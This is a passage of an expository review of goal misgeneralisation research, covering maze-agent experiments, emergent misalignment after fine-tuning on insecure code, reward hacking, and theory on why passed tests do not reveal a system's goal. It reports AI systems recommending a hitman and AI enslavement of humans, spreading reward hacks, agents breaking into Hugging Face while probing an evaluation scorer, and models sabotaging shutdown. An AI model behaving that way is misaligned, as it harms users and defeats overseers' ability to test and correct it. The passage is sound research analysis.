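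Ratings can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, the odds for A over C have to be 6 to 1. If the agent instead preferred C to A, no set of ratings would fit its choices. Brown and Young tested this by fitting each agent's ratings on three-quarters of its pairs and predicting which object it would reach more often in the rest. They excluded near-ties, where the two frequencies differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, averaged over 298 agents. These were the original 108 and another 190 that had trained with a distractor (an object that earned no reward) in the maze.

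The agents' consistent choices between unfamiliar objects are good evidence that they did not behave erratically out of distribution, since training had not required such consistency. The choices are weaker evidence that the agents had anything like an internal goal, because a network that steered towards whatever most strongly activated its cross detector would also choose consistently.

The experiment also measures which features an agent has learned to pursue, which is slightly different from measuring goal misgeneralisation. For an agent trained only on red crosses, 23 of the 276 pairs include a red cross, and choosing the other object in those pairs would be a clear mistake. In the other 253 pairs, neither choice is right or wrong by the training reward. The agent's choices there show which features it pursues, and one can infer from them where it would go wrong if the designers had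 wanted something else.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choice more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour, so such agents evidently don't always favour the same one. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of image-processing networks to favour shape.

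Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to pursue crosses, but still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Across the whole set, Brown and Young compared agents whose first object had a given feature with agents whose training was the same except for that feature. The feature's rating was much higher when it had been part of the first goal. Performance in the second stage can fail to reveal these preferences, because the mazes there contain no blue diamonds and an agent that would still head for one can do perfectly well.

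Training worked differently when the two objects shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, and it cared much less about crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Having already learned to go to red things, it had less to gain from learning about the cross. The training curves are consistent with this explanation, since reward often dropped when the goal changed but sometimes didn't if the new object had a feature the agent already pursued. When the objects shared a feature, agents therefore often valued the cross shape much less if it came second than if it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects had nothing in common.

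### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, without using the agent's own choices. Their method, "latent policy gradients", replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each of the four colours and six shapes, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

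In simplified form, the value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the probability p that the agent goes to the object when the alternative is to do nothing is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The simulated training adjusts the ten numbers to increase the quantity

J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the object. The second favours less certain choices, to reflect that real agents pursue their goals imperfectly. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so training stops when the object's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's best fit was τ = 0.698, which makes the final value about 1.43 and p about 81%.

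Each stage therefore raises the value of the current object to a fixed level and splits the increase between its colour and its shape. To see how this produces the effects above, suppose the fixed level is 1, all values start at zero, and colour and shape always share the increase equally.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
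| Red diamond, then red cross | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 1/2 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 1/2, and training splits the missing 1/2 between red and cross. The cross ends at 1/4, half of what it would have had without the first stage, while red rises to 3/4 and the diamond stays at 1/2. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. With a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 1/2 in either order. In the second row, the agent also values a red diamond (5/4) more than the red cross (1) it trained on last. This follows from the simplified arithmetic and is not a measurement, but it illustrates how an agent could pursue an old goal over the current one when both are present.

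The full method divides the increase unequally, using a table of fitted numbers called the saliency matrix. The matrix specifies how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers that of rings. The matrix, τ and a starting value make up 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share.

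Brown and Young compared the method with versions that use less information. In the table, the mismatch is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither) are from the observed ones, with zero for a perfect match. The last column gives the percentage of pairs for which the predicted object was correct, excluding near-tied pairs and episodes that ended with neither object.

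| Prediction based on | Mismatch | Right object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal probabilities) | 0.368 | – |
| The last training stage only | 0.204 | 71.69% |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 78.58% |
| Both stages in order (the full method) | 0.151 | 79.03% |
| Ratings fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

The full method closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between knowing nothing and fitting every agent separately. Its accuracy rises to 87.71% when Brown and Young score the three outcomes together. The earlier 89.73% is better compared with the 79.03%, because both come from predictions about two objects, although the earlier predictions could also draw on the same agent's other choices. Overfitting is not a serious worry, because the mismatch barely changed (0.153) when they left out a quarter of the training histories, fitted the 57 numbers to the rest, and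 predicted the histories they had left out. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance, with a mismatch of 0.185 against 0.378 for chance.

Knowing the first stage helps a lot, but knowing which stage came first adds almost nothing on average. This is partly expected, because in 48 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors the two objects share no feature, so the order should hardly matter for those agents. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not yet fully capture order effects.

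### Possibility and frequency

The 2026 study is less open than the earlier work to the objection that its failures were hand-picked, since Brown and Young chose the training combinations in advance and analysed all of them. It still doesn't show how often training produces wrong goals in general, because the researchers built in the ambiguity by using mazes with a single object, whose colour and shape always go together. The study does provide evidence that when training is ambiguous, the outcome follows a pattern.

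This result both supports and weakens the case for inspection. It supports the first premise, because it suggests that ambiguous training regularly produces wrong goals. But if developers could predict the learned goal from the training history, they would have less need to look inside the system. At present they couldn't do so for a complex system. Brown and Young fitted their model to about 82,000 measurements of agents in one kind of maze, and they supplied the list of ten features themselves, so it would not include a proxy that nobody had thought of.

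They also trained each agent with only one seed, using one algorithm and one type of network. Because a new seed could switch an agent from pursuing colour to pursuing shape in the earlier maze experiment, some individual results may be due more to luck than to training history. But luck can't explain the overall pattern of which features the agents pursued, because a model given only the training history picked the right object 79% of the time.

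In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment in which they could specify only some of the goals to the agent explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and which one they pursued was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment might determine the choice, and call this implicit goal conditioning.

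This doesn't necessarily conflict with the regularities that Brown and Young found, because their preferences are averages over 100 mazes. Suppose an agent reaches the cross first in 70 mazes and the ring first in 30. The ratings would show a 70% preference for crosses whether the choice was random or some detail of the layout settled it every time. A model can predict the 70% accurately without helping to predict which one the agent will reach first in the next maze. Much of the difficulty that Dorn and colleagues described therefore remains for a developer who wants to know what a particular system will do in a particular situation.

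Their finding also complicates the idea of a "learned goal". An agent that pursues crosses in some mazes and rings in others may have no single goal that explains its behaviour, or it may have a more complicated goal involving features nobody has noticed. An inspector who examined the agent only in mazes where it pursues crosses could correctly report that behaviour but would miss that it pursues rings elsewhere.

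A useful estimate of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs would need to come from training that nobody had deliberately made ambiguous. Shah and colleagues proposed identifying the features that stay fixed during training, varying each of them in tests and counting how many lead to goal misgeneralisation. Later work has instead widened the range of examples. In 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found the failure in agents trained on randomly generated gridworlds, though less of it with methods that choose training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. These results are enough to support the first premise, that the failure sometimes occurs, but not to calculate how many inspections a developer would need, on average, to reach an agent with a wrong goal.

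## Wrong goals in language models

CoinRun has an explicit reward function, in which only the coin earns points. Most of what a language model does has no equally clear specification. Developers want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they convey this through example answers for it to imitate and ratings of its own answers. These examples and ratings are often flawed, so a model that behaves badly may simply have learned what its training rewarded.

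In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use "reward hacking" to mean exploiting a misspecified reward. In one of their examples, people trained a system by rating its attempts to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping, so the raters rewarded it. This isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the feedback was wrong. A language model would support the first premise only if it misbehaved despite correct feedback and intact competence, and if one unintended goal explained the misbehaviour.

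### Training on insecure code

Much of the evidence concerns what Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. Its answers on other topics also changed. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Another model scored each answer for harm and coherence. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o, and the figure rose to about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

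Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same tasks did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without showing the same broad misbehaviour, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues infer that the broad misalignment depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, rather than on the code itself.

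The effect does not depend on code. GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers after training on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, even though the training data left out those instructions. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Misaligned answers were most common when the questions imitated the format of the training data.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers from fine-tuned models with different judges and cut-offs, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers,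 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological material. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious. GPT-4o's 20% is well above that, although the models are different.

### Replications

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but mostly failed to find it in open models. They trained 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about going after the person with a gun. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse than their secure copies in both training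 runs. Three other models were worse in one run.

These models usually became misaligned late in training, after learning 93% of the coding task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard the misalignment as an artefact of training for too long, which developers can avoid by stopping early. Stopping early works less well when the training material is closer to the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent it always meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance.

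In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out any item from the same subject area as the training data. On the eight original questions, training on insecure code produced an average misbehaviour rate that rounds to zero, while training on incorrect financial advice produced 18%. Across all the datasets, Ministral-3-14B changed most and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The training method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain why it changed so little.

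They saw no clear relation between misalignment and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, since the open models with a consistent effect in the earlier study all had more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the later one had 70 billion.

The effect therefore occurs in some models, but a developer can't assume that narrow training on bad examples will produce it. Where it does occur, the next step is to check whether it meets the definition of goal misgeneralisation.

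### Was the feedback correct?

Whether the insecure-code result is a case of goal misgeneralisation or misspecified feedback depends on the intended goal. The researchers wanted a model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged. By that standard the examples were correct, and the model learned more than they contained. For a company that wanted a trustworthy programming assistant, the examples would be wrong, and the model's insecure code would be a case of misspecified feedback. That still wouldn't explain everything the model did, because it also recommended murder, which none of the examples had done.

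The version in which users ask for insecure code is a cleaner example, because insecure code is then what the user wants. Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment there, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested it again with questions made to resemble the training data by adding a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either condition. GPT-4.1 therefore generalised badly from correct feedback, but GPT-4o, after the same training, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

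### Did competence survive?

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, and a judge may mistake the resulting errors for bad intentions. Gupta and colleagues complain that few studies check this carefully. Domingues and colleagues did, using tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Six of the eight models largely kept their abilities, staying within 1.7 percentage points of their original average score, while Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9. Since Ministral was also the most misaligned, lost ability may explain part of its apparent misalignment. Coherence fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B, though the models that became least coherent weren't always the most misaligned.

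Shah and colleagues' definition also depends on whether brief tuning would bring back the intended behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost vanished, but when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that request.

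Recovery can also look easier than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

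### One goal, a persona or a set of habits

Betley and colleagues deny that this is goal misgeneralisation, describing the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Harming people, an obvious candidate for such a goal, predicts the model's behaviour poorly. Four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and the model typically still refused openly harmful requests, which an agent that wanted to harm people would have reason to accept.

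The measurements from Domingues and colleagues also count against a single goal. For each kind of misbehaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. If a model was already deceptive in 60% of cases, for example, a shift of 0.5 would take it to 80%. The results below are averages over the 13 datasets.

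| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

The three models shifted by nearly the same amount overall, but Qwen3-8B became much more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and Gemma-3-4B did not. Individual training runs also differed in this way. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Behaviour profiles were more alike among the most misaligned models, perhaps only because their rates had less room to differ. If every model had learned the same harmful goal, the profiles would probably be more alike than this. The differences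 are easier to explain if each model learned its own set of habits, though different models could also have learned different goals.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies across questions. A model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, so the outcome must depend partly on what the model was like beforehand.

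Another explanation is that the model's persona changes. A language model learns from its training text how many kinds of people write, and the insecure code may push it towards writing like someone who doesn't mind doing harm. This would explain why the effect is so broad and why it matters whether the user asked for the flaws. Researchers have also linked some internal features to misaligned personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one persona-related part of a model's activations stopped broad misalignment from forming, but notes that this may have removed the model's capacity to represent any character.

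*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) provides similar evidence without fine-tuning. It put eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice in a model's prompt and then asked the model other questions. About a third of the scored answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with about 1% when the same text appeared as documents. Harmful content alone had little effect, so the model evidently continued a role that the prompt had given it. Fine-tuning may work differently, because it changes the model's weights.

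A single new persona can't explain why the misbehaviour depends so much on the wording of the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test that didn't mention fish, so its competence was intact. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. That fits the results, but a persona that appears only with the word "fish" is hard to distinguish from a habit that the word triggers.

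In another of their experiments, the model seems to have responded to the wording of an instruction rather than its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary material mixed with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. During training, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which was meant to explain away the odd answers. After training, most of the models never or hardly ever claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but nearly always did with it. They also did so at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A model that understood the instruction and pursued a goal should have treated the two prompts differently. The result looks more like an association with a few words, or a confused reading of them.

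### Reward hacking in realistic training

Developers are more likely to reward bad behaviour unknowingly, through a grader that accepts answers which don't do the task, than to fine-tune a model on thousands of bad examples by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of such rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own models. They found that when a model learned to hack the reward, misaligned behaviour spread beyond the tasks it was hacking. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human feedback left this model misaligned only in some contexts. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which trained models on hacks of harmless tasks, also found that the misbehaviour spread. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in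 two of the models that paper tested, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

The hacks themselves are not goal misgeneralisation, because the grader rewarded them. Misbehaviour outside the hacked tasks is harder to classify, because no grader had rewarded it, but training had not given correct feedback either. Langosco and colleagues' test can't classify it, because the test scores new behaviour with the old reward, and a program that grades code assigns no score to a conversation. If the model had learned to get the highest score by any means, that goal would explain new hacks on new tasks, and it would be the goal that the flawed reward had taught. A changed persona seems a better explanation for misbehaviour that earns no score, which that goal would not explain.

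MacDiarmid and colleagues substantially reduced the spread of misalignment from reward hacking with an "inoculation prompt", a sentence in the training prompt that presents the hack as acceptable. The hack still earns its reward, so if the model is learning only to seek reward, the sentence should have little effect. If the model is learning what sort of character it is, the effect should be large, because breaking a rule with permission reveals little about character. Once the instructions allow a hack, rewarding it is no longer a mistake, so any misalignment that remains is closer to goal misgeneralisation.

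Dubiński and colleagues created such a case by imitation, without reinforcement learning. They prompted GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully, then trained it on its false trivia answers with the same prompt. Every example did what the prompt asked, so the feedback was correct. When they then asked the eight non-trivia questions under that prompt, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned, although the prompt required honest and helpful ones. They observed no misalignment under a prompt that asked for correct trivia answers.

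This experiment is the closest one here to the coin at the end of the level. The examples were correct, the intended behaviour was written down, and the model departed from it on a kind of question that its training had not covered. However, the experiment does not show the model competently pursuing a different goal, because nearly nine in ten answers were acceptable and no known goal explains the others.

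### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and judged in its August 2026 report that their main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody has established that this was goal misgeneralisation, although it sounds like competent systems pursuing a proxy goal in a way nobody wanted.

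METR reconstructed the motive after the harm, from a record that might also fit other motives. Even if the reconstruction is right, it doesn't show whether the training feedback was correct. The agents' interest in the scorer would come from a misspecified reward if earlier training had rewarded exploiting graders, but it would be a proxy that had correlated with success if training had rewarded only genuine solutions. The agents may also have misread what the task allowed.

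Gupta and colleagues describe a precedent for such caution. One group reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and interpreted this as a sign of self-preservation. Later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. A comparable test for the agents at Hugging Face would be a contained evaluation with unambiguous limits, in which knowing about the scorer gave no advantage. If the agents still sought that knowledge, that would be evidence of a learned goal.

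### From games to language models

Some findings from the games do apply to language models. Training can produce a competent system that does things nobody rewarded, and ordinary scores may not reveal it. The effects of earlier training can also persist through later training. Brown and Young's maze agents still preferred blue diamonds after learning to pursue red crosses, and GPT-4o kept a trace of its insecure-code training after further training on 10,000 good examples. In both cases the old behaviour appeared when the test contained something from the earlier stage. The comparison is loose, because the maze agents had strong preferences, while GPT-4o showed the old behaviour in only about one answer in 250.

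Game-playing agents gave evidence of a goal by behaving consistently, but misaligned language models don't give the same evidence. The CoinRun agent repeatedly went to the end of the level, and a single rating for each object predicted most of the maze agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs. A misaligned language model gives a harmful answer to one question and a good answer to the next, and its behaviour can change with a phrase in the prompt. Researchers also can't score the new behaviour with a known reward, so they rely on a judge, and the choice of judge and cut-off together can change the result threefold.

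The first premise therefore holds for language models only in a weaker form. Training sometimes gives them harmful tendencies that their feedback did not call for, while leaving most of their abilities intact. These experiments don't show that such a model has a wrong goal. Inspectors might have to look for a tendency that is active only in certain contexts, rather than for a goal such as reaching a particular corner of a maze.

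## Why good behaviour in testing does not show which goal was learned

Suppose two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, give the same outputs on all the training examples but different outputs elsewhere. Any score based only on those training outputs will be equal for both, even if it judges every output correctly. According to Shah and colleagues, which setting training produces depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Developers usually hold back some examples for a test, which exposes a network that has only memorised its training data. But if the held-back examples come from the same range of situations, and θ₁ and θ₂ agree throughout that range, this test can't distinguish them either.

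The second premise is that behavioural tests before deployment may not show which goal a system learned. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to find a situation where testing and deployment differ.

### Many goals that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. It tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, but in general infinitely many rewards fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the superficial reasons for this from the serious one. One superficial reason is that rewards can differ only in their units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Another is that an empty goal, such as a reward that is equal everywhere, fits any behaviour. The serious reason is that two rewards can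 lead to the same choices in the environment where the agent was observed but different choices in another.

In one example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Or perhaps a second square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent goes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations predict the same moves in that grid, so watching the agent for longer would not show which is right.

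Knowing the goal would not remove all the uncertainty, because an agent's choices also depend on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that it wants to maximise successful outcomes, and that it has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds among the patients seen so far. The AI then meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy value. Two different models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier data:

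| | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that had learned the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that had learned the second would choose treatment 0. The earlier data can't show which model an AI learned, because only 40% of the earlier patients had healthy blood pressure and nobody observed how the other 60% would have done if theirs had been healthy. Of all the earlier patients, 20% had healthy blood pressure and succeeded with treatment 0, so that treatment's success rate under the new drug could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. For treatment 1, the range is 40% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, either treatment could have the higher success rate, and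 an AI that fits the earlier data could choose either.

Behaviour does exclude some choices when the new condition was common before. Suppose 90% of the earlier patients had healthy pressure, and treatment 1 succeeded for 80% of them when given, while treatment 0 succeeded for 40%. The ranges would then be 72% to 82% for treatment 1 and 36% to 46% for treatment 0. No beliefs that fit the data would favour treatment 0, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose it. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition under which an observer can rule out an action. The condition assumes that the AI is competent and that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, but someone testing for a wrong goal doesn't know this.

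### The ambiguity lemma

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns the argument about goals into a short theorem. Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other utility function, and S the set of distributions available for training. The theorem needs two definitions:

- Training is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if, on every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
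- Ũ *diverges substantially* from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U.

The lemma has two conditions. The training method may output any agent that is optimal for U on S, and training is ambiguous between U and a Ũ that diverges substantially from U. When both conditions hold, the method may output an agent that misgeneralises its goal outside S.

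To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so the method may output it. Because Ũ diverges substantially from U, the agent does very badly by U on some distribution outside S while remaining optimal for Ũ.

The paper illustrates this with a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, then under the paper's assumptions every optimal agent learns to predict what the engineer would say.

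The lemma is about training, but the same reasoning applies to tests. If U and Ũ also agree in every test situation, an agent that is optimal for Ũ passes all the tests.

The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that the training method may output *any* agent that is optimal in training. In the paper, "may" describes what the developers know, so the lemma doesn't give a probability. Real training methods have strong biases towards some of the solutions that fit the data, and Shah and colleagues expect these biases to make one goal much more likely than the other in most cases. Brown and Young successfully predicted which objects their maze agents would pursue, which is evidence of such biases. A developer who understood them well enough could reject the assumption. The lemma shows that, without further knowledge of how the method generalises, developers can't infer from optimal behaviour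 in training that the system has the intended goal.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a developer should learn from a test. After a system passes,

new odds of the intended goal = old odds × P(pass | intended goal) / P(pass | proxy)

If the intended goal and the proxy lead to the same action in a test, that action is equally probable under both, so observing it doesn't change the odds between them. A developer who starts out thinking the intended goal is nine times as likely as the proxy should still think so after a million such tests. They may have learned a lot about the system's competence, which makes it easy to mistake the results for evidence about its goal.

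Now suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the situations the system will meet is distinguishing, and that the developer draws tests independently and at random from those situations. Suppose also that a system with the intended goal passes every test, and one with the proxy fails only the distinguishing ones. The chance that n tests miss all the distinguishing situations is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

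| Tests | Chance of missing every distinguishing situation | A clean record multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, 10,000 tests without a failure would make the intended goal about 73% likely, and 30,000 would raise that to 95%. This is fairly encouraging, because developers can run tens of thousands of automated tests on many systems. But a system that handles a million requests a day would encounter about 100 situations daily in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a developer who had run 10,000 tests might easily have seen none.

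The calculation holds only if the developer draws the tests from the situations that the system will meet. If the developer draws them from the training distribution, and that distribution contains no distinguishing situations, no number of tests will include one.

### Searching instead of sampling

The main objection to the second premise is that competent testers look for the situations in which a system is most likely to go wrong, rather than sampling at random. A single clear failure in a situation where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour can settle a question that 10,000 passes on random tests left open.

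In an ideal case, searching for environments that reveal an agent's goal takes few experiments. Amin and Singh resolve their grid example by moving the walls. The agent's path in one new layout reveals that y is rewarding, and its path in another reveals that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. They then suppose an experimenter can build any environment from a fixed set of states. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst, and the experimenter adjusts the gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent. Each experiment tests many states at once and halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about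 20 would be enough.

Amin and Singh say it is unrealistic to expect anyone to control an agent's environment as completely as their method requires. The method also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every experiment, so it doesn't act differently when it is being experimented on.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies a search during training. For a policy π in a level θ, let V(π, θ) be the expected return. The policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

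regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour on at most a share ε of the levels, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, because that policy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and so at most ε on average. Training that includes a few such levels may therefore still produce the wrong goal.

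In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that regret low. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent changes. This does not require information about what the proxy is. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. Its return is therefore within ε of the best possible on any mix of those levels, including the mix in deployment.

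The experiments used three small maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, whereas 2% had been enough in Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based training method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest of these methods generalised well in all three games even at 0.001%.

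That version used a separate program to solve each maze exactly and calculate the best possible return, which developers could seldom do in practice. A more realistic version estimated the best return from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level. In the game with keys and chests, where an agent seldom scores highly in a distinguishing level by chance, the more flexible of the two adversaries did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. In the main experiments, the methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels at the start, because the adversary could only repeat or modify the levels it had. Allowing modifications that turned ordinary levels into distinguishing ones could prevent this failure.

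A language model can also suggest where to search. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a maze game and 300 recorded runs of an agent, and asked how the training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together. The result is impressive, but the task was easier than the real one because the prompt described the kind of problem to look for, and GPT-4's training data may have included this experiment. Today's models would probably do better.

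Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many functions that fit the training data, for example by training several networks, and deferring to people when the functions disagree. A disagreement may reveal a situation where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour, even if nobody has guessed the proxy. They warn that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may defer too often. The method would also miss any proxy that all the networks had learned.

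### Where a search can fail

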